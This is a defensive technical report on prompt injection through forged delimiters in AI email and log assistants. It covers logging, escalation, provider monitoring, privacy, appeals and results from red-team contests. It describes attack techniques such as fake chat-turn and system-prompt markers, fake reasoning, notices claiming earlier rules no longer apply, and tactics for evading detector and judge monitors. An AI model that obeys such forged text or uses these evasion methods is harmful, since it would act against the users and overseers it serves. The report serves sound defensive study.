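An assistant that answers customers automatically has no worker to read the notice. When its detector is fairly confident, it could pass the email to staff and send the customer the same message it uses for anything it can't handle, such as "A colleague will reply to you soon." If complicated complaints and unreadable attachments also trigger that message, a forger learns very little from it, and an honest customer still gets an answer. With the original detector, however, this would send staff about a thousand innocent emails a day, so the company would need a stricter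 threshold or a second check before handing emails over.

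## Recording attempts and sending them to reviewers

An application can record the forged tag in the refund email without changing what the sender or the support worker sees. The record may not be needed for weeks, until the same sender writes again or an honest customer asks why the company limited their account. Someone then has to work out what happened from whatever the application kept.

### What a record should contain

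A record of the refund email might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the refund email | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Time and request ID | When the worker asked for the summary, and the ID of that request | Finding the same event in other systems |
| Original text | The passage around the tag, in base64, and a hash of the whole email | Judging the attempt and grouping copies of it |
| Delimiter family | Application delimiter, exact copy | Choosing the right fix |
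| Control tokens | None reached the model | Checking the tokenizer |
| Source of the text | Body of an incoming email, with a pseudonym for the sender | Counting the flag against the right person |
| Account | Pseudonym of the support worker | Finding the worker who saw the summary |
| Action taken | Tag passed on as ordinary text, notice shown | Explaining the decision later |
| Model's response | Summary reported an approved refund, no tool calls | Seeing whether the forgery worked |

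The application should store the passage in a form that can't affect the log itself, such as Base64. Base64 writes any text using only letters, digits and three symbols, so an email can't use a line break to start what looks like a separate log entry. Anyone can decode Base64, so it doesn't keep the text secret. It also makes searching harder, which is one reason to give the delimiter family its own field. Recording the family helps developers decide whether to repair the tokenizer or the code that builds the prompt.

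The action an application ordered may differ from what happened. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews what agents do and can stop a conversation. Its alerts have a `request_paused` field, but a value of "true" only means that OpenAI registered a block. The agent may have continued, and the block doesn't reverse anything the agent had already done. An email assistant that can issue refunds should therefore record both the order to cancel a payment and the bank's confirmation that no money left the account.

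The same system is a good model for sending alerts. OpenAI's first message to the developer contains only an alert ID, and the developer's software then fetches the details with a key that has permission to read them. Security alerts often end up in chat channels and on people's phones, so including the details in the alert could expose a customer's email to many more employees.

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends hashing the username or email address to create the pseudonyms. A plain hash is weak protection, because anyone with a list of customers' addresses can hash each one and compare the results with the log. A keyed hash mixes in a secret key, so only someone with the key can make that comparison. The company should store the key separately from the log.

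### A log full of prompt injections

Security staff increasingly ask language models to summarise their logs. This is risky with a log of forged delimiters because it consists largely of text meant to deceive a language model.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured the danger on ordinary security logs. Attackers control many fields in these logs, including the web address they request and the name their browser reports. For each test, the researchers generated 200 log entries, 120 of which recorded attacks, and added an injection to one field of each attack entry. They then asked GPT-4o mini to classify the entry, summarise it or recommend a response. One type of injection forged the structure of the prompt, for example with a closing log tag followed by a verdict that the entry was harmless. Another claimed to come from an administrator.

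The table shows how often the injections worked. A summary counted as misled if it accepted the injected instruction, left out the attack, or described the activity as harmless when the log showed otherwise.

| Defence | Forged structure, summaries | Forged structure, classification | False authority, summaries | False authority, classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 17% | 49% | 68% |
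| Fields in tags, with a warning | 75% | 17% | 44% | 15% |
| Tags, warning and keyword filter | 27% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| Tags, warning and constrained output | 38% | 16% | 24% | 33% |

With constrained output, the model could only choose from prepared answers. It still chose a harmless one 38% of the time, presumably because the forged tag had already affected how it read the entry. The keyword filter, which runs before the model reads anything, lowered the figure to 27%. Each figure has a margin of error of 7 to 9 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

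Most of the misled summaries left the attack out or played it down rather than calling it "benign", so a program that searched for that word would have missed nearly all of them. Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never worked in the classification task, so a company that tested its log assistant only with such orders would get a falsely reassuring result.

These numbers come from one small, old model and synthetic logs, and the attacker never adapted to the defences. Newer models may well do better, but I don't expect them to be immune, given how well forged user messages worked on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4.

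The attack has also worked on a commercial product, Google's Gemini Cloud Assist. Tenable, a security company, sent a web request with a prompt hidden in the browser-name field, and the assistant followed the prompt when a user asked about the logs. The user would have had to click "Additional prompt details" to see the injected text. SecurityWeek reports that Google has fixed the weakness.

*Sieve*, a tool described in *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026), reduces the exposure by showing the model only a few sample lines. The model uses them to write a program that searches the full log. The samples can still include an attacker's line, so the paper suggests that a person check the program before it runs on critical logs.

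Most questions about forged delimiters don't need a model. Ordinary code can count records by family, source and outcome, because the application chose the values in those fields. If a judge model filters the alerts, certain events should bypass it, such as a payment that follows a forgery. People should also read a random sample of the alerts the judge dismissed. Pandey and Bhujang recommend requiring the judge to cite the fields that support any verdict of "harmless", which at least gives the reviewer something to check.

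### Three levels of response

Most records never need a human reader. A company could sort them like this:

| Level | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Count only | One email with a stray closing tag and no instruction | The application adds one to the totals for that family and source |
| Grouped review | Twelve emails from one address, each with a different spelling of the tag | Once a day, a reviewer reads a few emails from each group and makes one decision for the group |
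| Immediate escalation | The agent starts a refund that matches a forged approval | The application holds the payment and alerts whoever is on duty |

A leaked secret marker should raise a case to at least grouped review, because the company needs to find out how the marker leaked. If the marker came from someone else's request and appears just before a new instruction, the case should get immediate attention.

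A tool call after a forgery is the best sign that the attempt may have worked. Agents also call tools routinely, so the application should compare the call with the user's request and the forged text. If a support worker asked only for a summary and the agent tries to refund the amount named in the email, the forgery very likely caused the call.

Repeated attempts by the same sender usually justify reviewing them as a group. If the assistant can spend money and a sender changes the delimiter after each failure, the application should send the attempts straight to a human reviewer.

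How much the application should do before that person arrives depends on whether it can undo the action. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated the choice for 73 attack cases on a computer network over two days:

- When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 cases. The median time was 28.7 minutes, and the work took 76 reviews a day.
- When a language model isolated anything it called malicious with at least 80% confidence, it contained 17 cases at a median of 8.9 minutes. People had to review only 6 alerts a day. Of the model's 16 actions a day, 2 hit innocent targets, such as an engineer working on an incident.

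Requiring 95% confidence reduced this to 1.3 wrongful actions out of 14, so the share of mistakes fell only from about 12% to 9%. Automation was faster but contained about half as many attacks, partly because the model closed some real alerts as harmless. The simulation didn't involve forged delimiters, but its findings seem to apply to them too. Holding a refund for half an hour is a reasonable automatic response, but closing an account is not.

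### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an alert is real, V the value of catching a real attempt and c the cost of a review. A review is worthwhile when

pV > c.

In the earlier example of a million messages, 8.3% of alerts were real. If a review costs $5, V must exceed $5 ÷ 0.083, or about $60. The other examples in this report give very different thresholds for the same $5 review:

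| Alert | Chance that it is real | Catching it must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Email assistant's original detector | 0.94% | $530 |
| String matcher at a company that sells AI software | 1.8% | $280 |
| Detector in the million-message example | 8.3% | $60 |
| The same detector, confirmed by a good judge model | 62% | $8 |
| String matcher at a florist | 90% | $6 |

V is easy to set too high because it is the loss the review would prevent, which may be much less than the amount the attacker wants. Suppose a forged email asks for a $200 refund, and a manager who approves refunds would catch 90% of these frauds anyway. The review then prevents an average loss of about $20, which isn't enough to justify it at 8.3%.

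Grouping identical alerts can make them worth reviewing. Fifty alerts worth $10 each would fail the test separately, but if one $5 review settles all fifty, it could prevent $500 of losses. 8.3% of that is about $41, which is more than the review costs.

The rule depends on p, which a company can't know until someone has reviewed some alerts. The company should therefore review a small random sample even when review isn't justified under the rule, and repeat this when its customers or detector change. Catching a new kind of forgery can also help protect later requests, and that benefit is hard to price.

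### The case against escalation

For many applications, I think counting attempts is enough. If the email assistant only displays summaries, and the support worker already sees a notice beside the suspicious one, that worker is in effect the reviewer. Sending the email to a security team would add very little. Escalation also happens too late to be the main protection, which comes from the tokenizer, the prompt-building code and the limits on what the agent can do.

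Extra alerts can make reviewers worse at their job. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that overloaded analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alerts, skimming by severity and relying too heavily on the scores their tools assign. *CORTEX* (2025) gives the example of the breach at the US retailer Target, where alerts from the company's security vendor were overlooked among many others.

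An attacker can flood the review queue with a thousand emails containing obvious forged tags. They cost almost nothing to send, but reviewing them one by one would cost the company $5,000, while the email that matters waits in the same queue. Grouping helps if the emails are similar, and a separate queue for attempted payments helps even if they aren't.

Review also reduces the privacy of the people whose messages the company reads. Support staff read customers' emails anyway, but someone who confides in a chatbot may not expect a line of code in the conversation to lead an employee to read it.

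These objections are weaker when an agent can send money, change passwords or run programs, because one undetected successful attack can cost far more than years of reviews. Even then, they are a reason to escalate based on what the agent did rather than the mere presence of a delimiter.

### Safety identifiers

When a company uses a hosted model, the provider also monitors requests. OpenAI recommends that developers attach a safety identifier, a stable pseudonym for the end user, to each request. For visitors who haven't logged in, developers can use a session ID. The identifier lets OpenAI act against one person instead of the developer's whole organisation.

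OpenAI says that for its GPT-5 models, it may first delay a streamed answer while it runs more checks. An organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds gets errors and a warning email, and loses access if the high-risk requests continue after a set period, usually seven days. When OpenAI is highly confident that an individual has violated its policies, it blocks that person's identifier from its models completely, and it says it cannot currently reverse such a block.

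OpenAI's criteria for these blocks currently concern suspicious biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a separate process for its strongest cybersecurity models. If the developer supplies user identifiers, OpenAI may temporarily revoke one user's access after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access.

Neither set of criteria mentions forged delimiters. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit attempts to circumvent its safeguards, but OpenAI has no obvious way to tell a customer's copy of the email tag from the company's own. The company shouldn't expect its provider to catch such forgeries.

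The identifier can also point to the wrong person. When a support worker summarises a hostile email, the request carries the worker's identifier, even though a customer wrote the dangerous text. If OpenAI blocked the worker, the company's best evidence of a mistake would be its own record of where the text came from. OpenAI's *Safety* reference shows that a case record includes the identifier, the type of notice (warning or deactivation) and a reason, which may be blank. To find the messages that led to a notice, the company needs to store the same identifier in its own log.

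### Who may read the prompts

The large cloud companies all look for abuse, but they differ in what data they keep and who may read it. The table covers the main arrangements described by Microsoft, Google Cloud, Google's *Abuse monitoring* page for the Gemini API, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

| Service | What the provider keeps | For how long | Which people may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
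| Microsoft Foundry, models sold by Azure | Prompts and responses selected for human review | No period stated | Authorised Microsoft employees, if the content was flagged or belongs to a suspicious pattern |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts that need investigation | Up to 90 days | Authorised Google employees |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" from other companies | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Authorised Google employees, for flagged prompts |
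| Gemini API | Prompts, context and responses | 55 days | Authorised Google employees, for flagged content |
| Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI's closed models | Flagged traffic | Up to 30 days | None mentioned, because the analysis is automated |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic | Up to 30 days | AWS reviewers, for flagged traffic |

Microsoft gives the most detail about its reviewers. They look up individual requests by ID from secured workstations, and a team manager must approve temporary access. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there. By default, AI models and other automated tools also review samples of suspicious traffic, without storing the prompts for that purpose.

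The rules for sharing and reviewing a model's customer data can depend on where a company buys the model. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that Amazon's customers had to let Anthropic keep their prompts for 30 days, with human review. AWS's *Data retention* now describes that sharing mode as a legacy setting with no effect, and AWS does the review itself. Google Cloud still requires customers to share Claude Fable 5 data with Anthropic.

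Customers can sometimes opt out of storage or human review. Microsoft lets approved customers switch off both if they have an account team or are in an eligible programme, though automated review may continue. Google Cloud exempts customers with a master agreement from prompt logging for most of its own models. On Amazon Bedrock, an organisation can forbid human review across all its accounts, but it then loses access to models that require such review, including Fable 5. Nothing is stored when customers use Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock, whatever setting they choose.

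Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the main reason for keeping data, which is to find misuse spread over several sessions and accounts. Under the new arrangement, eligible companies can store the data in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems search it for serious misuse and send any flags to the company's own reviewers. The arrangement is attractive to banks and law firms, which often have strict rules about who may see a document.

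### Privacy and retention

The company has to make the same choices about its own log. Replacing names with pseudonyms reduces the harm from a leak, but the emails themselves may contain names, addresses and medical details. Under European data protection law, pseudonymised records are still personal data for a company that can link them back to people.

The company could keep different parts of a record for different periods: bare counts for a year, the text of unreviewed attempts for 30 days, and escalated cases until they are closed and the time for an appeal has passed. These periods are only a starting point. If a campaign sent one spelling every six weeks, the company would delete the text of each unreviewed attempt before the next one arrived, although the counts would still show the campaign.

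Deleting the company's copy of an attempt doesn't delete the provider's copy. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if required by law or needed to prevent harm. It can exclude approved customers' content from these logs, with some exceptions, but it still keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review. Google can keep suspicious prompts for 90 days, so a company that uses Google Cloud and promises customers deletion within 30 days may break that promise.

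People should also know that someone may read their messages. Al-Sibai described in Futurism an angry reaction when OpenAI disclosed, in the middle of a long blog post, that human reviewers read some flagged chats and may refer threats of violence to the police. A forged tag is much less serious, but customers are likely to object to undisclosed review for the same reason. More of them would see a sentence in the chat window than a paragraph in the privacy policy.

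### Appeals

A flag shows only that something needs checking. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which concerns violence, describes how trained reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and past behaviour before deciding whether to dismiss a flag, investigate further or ban the user. Reviewers need similar context to judge forged delimiters.

The providers all leave some room to contest a decision. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says the company will reverse an enforcement action if an appeal succeeds, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that it can't unblock a safety identifier. Microsoft usually lets a customer explain or fix the problem first, except in severe or recurring cases. AWS may email the account's owner for an explanation and can suspend customers who don't reply, so someone should monitor that inbox.

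A developer complained in *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that the reply to an appeal named neither the prompt nor the rule involved. If OpenAI repeatedly blocks requests by mistake, its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* asks users to send the exact message they received, the model, the time, the request ID and a short description of the task. A good log would already contain most of these details.

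A company can give a better reply than the one that developer received and still keep its filter private. It can tell the customer when they sent the flagged message and that it contained text resembling the assistant's formatting. Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the appeal. If the customer wins, the company should remove the flag from their history so that the next harmless tag doesn't look like a repeat offence.

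### Good-faith research

Researchers who test an application for weaknesses behave much like attackers, so a monitor that counts attempts will flag them. OpenAI acknowledges that its cybersecurity checks may flag legitimate research. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme grants access after a review, but each approval covers only a particular person or service, workspace or project, model and product. OpenAI also has a disclosure programme for reporting vulnerabilities.

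A smaller company can publish a short policy instead. The policy might allow researchers to test delimiters from their own accounts, as long as they don't touch other customers' data, stop once they have shown a weakness exists, and report it privately. In return, the company would promise not to suspend them or take legal action for tests within those limits. Researchers could register an account in advance so that reviewers know its flags come from research.

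Attackers can register too, so the exemption should protect the account without switching off any safeguards. The application would still record a registered researcher's forgeries and hold any refunds that followed.

People shouldn't have to register to be protected, either. The web developer who reported the stray email tag wasn't trying to test anything and wouldn't have read the policy. Reviewers should be able to mark such a report as helpful, clear the flag and send the report to whoever can fix the leak.

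## What recorded attempts have taught defenders

One company's log rarely contains enough forged delimiters to show how attackers in general behave. Most of the public evidence comes from contests in which people attack a system and the organisers keep a record of every attempt.

The early contests covered only direct injection. In HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest, participants tried to make a model abandon its task and print a set phrase. The organisers collected more than 600,000 attacks and drew on them and on earlier research to list 29 techniques. Tensor Trust, an online game from about the same time, has a list of 16 attack strategies. *SoK* points out that HackAPrompt's list has no category for social engineering, such as false claims of authority or urgency. Two thirds of the attacks *SoK* sampled from a later contest, LLMail-Inject, used social engineering.

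### LLMail-Inject

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the public test closest to the refund email. Participants wrote emails to a simulated user, who then asked an assistant to summarise or search the inbox. An attacker won if the assistant sent the word "confirmation" to a particular address without the user requesting it. In the hardest version, the attacker had to get the assistant to send a profit forecast from another email in the inbox.

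The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025. It had 40 levels, one for each combination of four inbox set-ups, two models (Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o mini) and five defences:

- spotlighting
- a commercial text classifier from Microsoft
- TaskTracker, a probe that compares the model's activations before and after it reads the emails
- a judge model
- all four together

Participants knew which defence they faced and how it worked, and they weren't penalised for failed attempts. After each attempt, they learned whether the defence had flagged their email and whether the assistant had called the email tool with the right details, but they couldn't read the assistant's reply.

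About 3,000 of the 370,724 submissions (0.8%) succeeded. Without the detectors, about 24,000 would have. The organisers know which blocked attacks would have worked because they ran the model on every email it retrieved, including those a detector had flagged. The assistant called the email tool for about 19% of the flagged submissions and only 4% of the others, which suggests that attackers often had to weaken an attack to hide it. A company that stops flagged emails before the model reads them can't tell which of them would have worked unless it replays them later on a copy of the assistant with no real tools.

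The top-ranked teams frequently forged delimiters. They copied Phi-3's markers for a user turn, an assistant turn and the end of a turn, so that the model would treat the next sentence as a new request. On Phi-3 these strings may have become real control tokens, since the first phase didn't remove them. On GPT-4o mini they were probably only lookalikes, but teams could adapt an attack from one model to the other with minor changes. One prize winner kept a structure that worked and had a language model write new emails around it. About one in 10 to 15 of these got through.

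*SoK* labelled 4,000 attack templates from this phase and found forged structure, such as fake tags, turns or tool results, in 76% of them. The figure for 13 published benchmarks was 35%, ranging from 0% in PromptInject, which has only five templates, to 94% in AgentDojo. Most of the contest's attempts failed, so the 76% measures what attackers tried rather than what worked.

### How the detectors compared

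The table covers the three detectors as they were in the first phase. The second column gives the average number of submissions a team made before its first success. The next two give recall (the true positive rate) for attacks that made the assistant call the email tool. The last column is based on 1,000 real work emails from Enron, a former energy company.

| Detector | Attempts before success | Recall, first-phase attacks | Recall, second-phase attacks | Innocent emails flagged |
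|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 89 | 60.4% | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| TaskTracker | 159 | 76.1% | 89.6% | 4.0% |
| Judge model | 506 | 99.4% | 96.5% | 5.0% |

Some teams needed far more attempts than others, so the typical team probably succeeded sooner than the averages suggest. The averages also leave out teams that gave up. In the hardest version with GPT-4o mini, 31.8% of the teams that tried to beat the judge succeeded, compared with 60.0% for the text classifier and 16.6% for all the defences combined.

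The judge looks like the best detector, but it flagged one in 20 innocent emails. Combining the detectors raised recall to 99.8%, but 10% of the Enron messages set off at least one of them. At that rate, flagging every email that set off any detector would give the email assistant's company 10,000 false alarms a day. The recall and Enron tests may have used different thresholds for the first two detectors, so neither would necessarily achieve both of its figures at a single threshold.

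The text classifier did badly because many attacks read like ordinary work emails. In one successful submission, the writer asked a colleague to send a forgotten confirmation, complained about an angry boss and offered pizza and beer as thanks. The text contained no delimiter and no mention of an assistant.

### Harmless submissions

Abdelnabi and colleagues noticed that participants might also send emails without an attack to see how the defences reacted. They used a language model to label the submissions that hadn't triggered the email tool. It found no injection in 9,452 different emails from the first phase and 2,500 from the second, although a few of these may be attacks it missed.

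A company's detection logs would probably have no record of harmless test emails, because nothing in them would set off a detector. A sender may therefore have learned a lot from these tests before the company records their first forged tag. When a sender is worth investigating, a reviewer should also look at their earlier unflagged messages, if the company still has them.

Attackers also appear to have changed their style. Emails labeled "unclear", which seemed to address a person but might have been meant for the assistant, rose from about 14% of distinct emails in the first phase to 36% in the second.

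### What changed in the second phase

The second phase began in March 2025 and received 90,916 submissions in five weeks. The organisers had used the first phase to improve the defences:

- They removed special tokens from incoming emails, which dealt directly with the leading teams' favourite method.
- They built a blocklist from successful attacks. A language model wrote paraphrases of each sentence, and the organisers used these to decide how close a new sentence had to be before the system blocked it.
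- They updated the text classifier, moved TaskTracker to newer models and rewrote the judge's instructions.
- They told the assistant not to follow instructions in emails, and put delimiters around the user's request and the emails.

The success rate fell to 0.3%, and nobody beat the combined defences on GPT-4o mini. But these changes were made together, so the fall can't be attributed to any one of them. The organisers had also dropped two of the four inbox set-ups, and some of the participants were different. The rate also depends on how many attempts each team makes, since a team that sends a hundred failed variations lowers it without making the system safer.

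The attacks seem to have become harder to detect. The original text classifier caught 60.4% of the first-phase attacks but only 42.5% of the later ones. A company that tracked only its overall success rate could easily miss such a decline.

Removing the special tokens didn't stop teams from forging delimiters. One team invented markers that resembled the end of a tool result, borrowing the idea from SQL injection. Another used ordinary tags for a summary and a user message, and copied the format of the judge's verdicts. This fits Yang's finding that lookalikes get past every filter for the exact strings.

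A company that introduces changes one at a time can learn more than the contest showed. If it has to introduce several at once, it can replay its recorded attempts with each defence switched off in turn. But replay tests a defence only against past attacks, and a live attacker would try something else.

Recorded attacks are also useful for testing new models. In earlier benchmarks, fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injections, but 32% of the replayed contest attacks did. Against GPT-5 with its reasoning set to high, 22.8% of the contest attacks succeeded, compared with at most 0.2% of attacks in earlier tests with agents. Those tests mostly reuse a few templates, so a model can do well on them without being able to resist a wider range of attacks.

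### Two contests with agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, a much larger contest held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Participants could attack the agent directly or plant text in something it would read.

Forging a new system prompt was one of the most common strategies, and variants of it worked against every model and in every scenario. Participants put the forged prompt inside system tags from several chat formats. Some forged prompts replaced all the agent's rules, while others only added an exception to one. An exception may be harder for a reviewer to notice because the rest of the prompt looks right. Other participants forged the model's reasoning, or a notice that a new session had started and the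 earlier rules no longer applied.

The later contest in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* used only planted text. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The organisers used language models to identify 27 strategies and assign them to the attempts. The table shows the five that involve forged structure and three others for comparison.

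| Strategy | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reasoning | 13,878 | 4.3% |
| Fake syntax and delimiters | 56,603 | 4.0% |
| Fake user and assistant messages | 56,909 | 3.7% |
| Forged tool output | 38,100 | 3.7% |
| Fake system prompt | 81,879 | 3.6% |
| False urgency | 64,244 | 3.3% |
| Text in other languages | 1,550 | 1.9% |
| Emotional appeals | 1,152 | 1.6% |

Attempts with forged structure succeeded slightly more often than average. But the average attempt combined four strategies, so one with a fake delimiter might have succeeded because of something else in the email.

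The evidence is a little stronger for attacks that transfer to other models. The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on 15 models. Attacks with fake delimiters, fake messages or ready-made tool calls transferred best, each succeeding about 30% of the time. Most of the 2,679 attacks had originally beaten less robust models, so the ranking might be different for attacks that had beaten the strongest ones.

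Those stronger attacks were rare, but they often worked on other models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A company that tests several models should therefore look first at the attacks that beat the most robust one. It should also run each attack several times, because many successful attacks failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model.

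A few people can have a large effect on contest data. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. One person submitted 63 nearly identical attacks built around a fake control panel for a simulation. Together, these attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Without them, the contest might have given a rather different picture of which strategies work.

### Attempts against real systems

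There is less evidence from deployed systems, but it comes from people with something to gain. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes an attempt to deceive the automated auditors that check Workers, the small programs customers run on Cloudflare's network. In March 2026, Cloudflare's security team found a script with thousands of lines of comments labeled as a notice to AI code reviewers. The comments repeated, in several languages, that the code was legitimate and safe. A language model reviewing the code reads such comments, even though computers skip them when running the program.

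After this discovery, Cloudflare tested the trick. An initial test on short pieces of code suggested that the comments mostly backfired. The team then added between one and 1,000 comments to each of 100 known malicious or abusive scripts and asked seven unnamed models for verdicts, in 18,400 calls. With 20 comments, one cheaper model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67%, while most of the others changed little or improved. With 1,000 comments, five of the seven models detected more of the scripts than with none.

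Cloudflare concluded that the comments worked best when they made up less than 1% of a file, since average detection was then 53.3%, compared with 67.3% for the original scripts. File size may explain much of that difference. Comments are most likely to make up such a small share in very large files, which the models handled badly anyway:

| File size | Scripts | Detected without comments | Detected with 20 comments |
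|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 12.3% |

Among files of similar size, 20 comments changed the detection rate by only a few points. Hiding malicious code in a huge file of harmless code was much more effective, and it needs no message to the auditor.

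Some models responded to 1,000 comments with garbled text or refusals. If a program treats anything other than "malicious" as permission to continue, these responses help the attacker as much as a wrong verdict would. An auditor should hold a script for another check when the model gives no valid answer.

Cloudflare recommends removing comments before the model reads the code. This works well because comments don't affect what the program does. The email assistant can't remove the words of an email in the same way, because it has to summarise them.

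Injections seem to be rare and repetitive on the open web. *SoK* cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found just over 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found that most came from a fairly small set of recurring templates, with many rare variants. Many aren't hostile. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google found pranks and helpful suggestions, such as asking an agent to tell its users to check facts, as well as attempts to steal data or delete files.

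### What a log can tell a company

Defenders can use recorded delimiters to infer what attackers believe about an application. If forged emails use markers from five model families, the senders are probably guessing. If they all use the company's own email tag, the tag has leaked. If they start using a tag the company introduced last week, the leak is recent.

A log can also show which parts of an application attackers prefer. Several leading teams in LLMail-Inject put their injections in the subject line, and one found that this easily got past the judge. OpenSkyNet cleans the body of an email but inserts the subject unchanged, which looks especially risky given these results. Developers can also use new variants as test cases. If a filter misses a forged marker with an added exclamation mark, they can check what other punctuation gets through.

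However, a log triggered by a detector's alerts omits the attacks that the detector missed. The contest recorded the pizza email because the assistant sent an unauthorised message, regardless of whether the detectors flagged the text. A company should likewise record any tool call that the user didn't ask for, and then look for the text that caused it.

A company can also estimate how many attempts it misses by running two detectors that work in different ways. If the first catches n₁ real attempts, the second catches n₂, and m of these are the same attempts, then

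estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. LLMail-Inject can be used to check it because the organisers know the true total. In the first phase, the text classifier caught 60.4% of the attacks that triggered the tool, TaskTracker caught 76.1%, and at least one of them caught 89.0%, so the two overlapped on 47.5%. The formula estimates the total as 60.4 × 76.1 ÷ 47.5, or about 96.8% of the true figure. It accounts for roughly 8 of the 11 percentage points that both detectors missed.

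The estimate is too low because some attacks are hard for both detectors to catch. Two string matchers with similar lists would give a much worse estimate. Someone also has to remove the false alarms before counting, or the result will be meaningless.

### Contestants and criminals

Skilled attackers may leave few traces. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* quotes the winner, who complained about not being able to read the assistant's replies because "an attacker would test on their own accounts first". Someone who can buy the same assistant can make all 506 attempts on their own account and send the company one email that works. Cloudflare's script also stood out because it contained thousands of lines of comments, when a more careful author would have used twenty.

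In the 2026 contest, contestants could read the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A criminal would usually have to guess both. Contestants also had no reason to avoid attention, and prizes for solving many levels encouraged them to reuse whatever worked.

Criminals first have to get their text in front of an agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports on two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. The attackers pushed their websites up the search results so that agents would find them, and hid instructions where human visitors wouldn't see them. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam. Contest data contains almost no information about how attackers reach agents, because the organisers deliver the text for them.

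Forged structure also appears less often in disclosed incidents than in LLMail-Inject. *SoK* found it in five of 13 incidents from 2024 to 2026. The sample is small, and researchers rather than criminals may have found many of those weaknesses. Still, a company that bases its priorities on contests alone could spend too much on defending against forged delimiters and too little on checking where documents come from.

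### Training on recorded attempts

A company can use its log to train a better detector, but it must label the messages carefully. If it labels every email from a suspicious sender as an attack, it will include the sender's harmless tests and teach the detector to flag ordinary messages. If nearly all the training examples that contain a delimiter are attacks, the detector may learn to treat every delimiter as hostile. It would then be more likely to flag messages like the one from the web developer who reported a stray tag. The company should add innocent messages with the same delimiters, preferably from its own customers.

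Near-duplicates can make a detector's test results look better than they should. If a team sends 200 emails that differ by only a word and a developer splits the data at random, near-identical emails will end up in both the training set and the test set. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest splitting by team and phase instead. A company could split by sender and date for the same purpose. Testing on the most recent attempts would also show whether the detector can catch new methods.

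An attacker could also try to influence the detector's training. Sending hundreds of emails that contain forged tags and mention a particular product might train the detector to flag innocent complaints about that product. Limiting the number of training examples from each sender would make this harder, although an attacker with many addresses could get around the limit.

### Publishing them

Contest organisers disagree about how much to release. Abdelnabi and colleagues published all their data, including the successful attacks, and acknowledge that attackers could use it too. They demonstrated the risk by having GPT-5.4 extract 12 families of techniques from successful second-phase attacks and write 500 new prompts based on them. Without further refinement, 90 of the prompts worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2.

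The organisers of the other two contests were more cautious. They planned to keep the Agent Red Teaming benchmark as a private leaderboard to prevent misuse and to stop developers from tuning their models to known attacks. After the 2026 contest, the organisers released 95 attacks on Qwen that hadn't worked on any closed model. They gave each participating lab the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and shared the full data with British and American government institutes.

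Keeping old attacks secret probably achieves little now. *SoK* has combined 20 public datasets into a collection of 444,498 different attack instructions that anyone can download, and a forged chat turn of a familiar type adds almost nothing to it. But a company that finds a new method that works on current products should tell the affected developer privately and allow time for a fix.

Companies also have less freedom to publish than contest organisers. Everyone who entered LLMail-Inject agreed that their submissions could become public, and the emails contained no personal information. But the refund email may include a real customer's name and order number, possibly those of someone whose address the forger used. The company can still publish how many attempts of each type it saw, which parts of the application they targeted and how often they worked, but not which spellings its filter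 caught.
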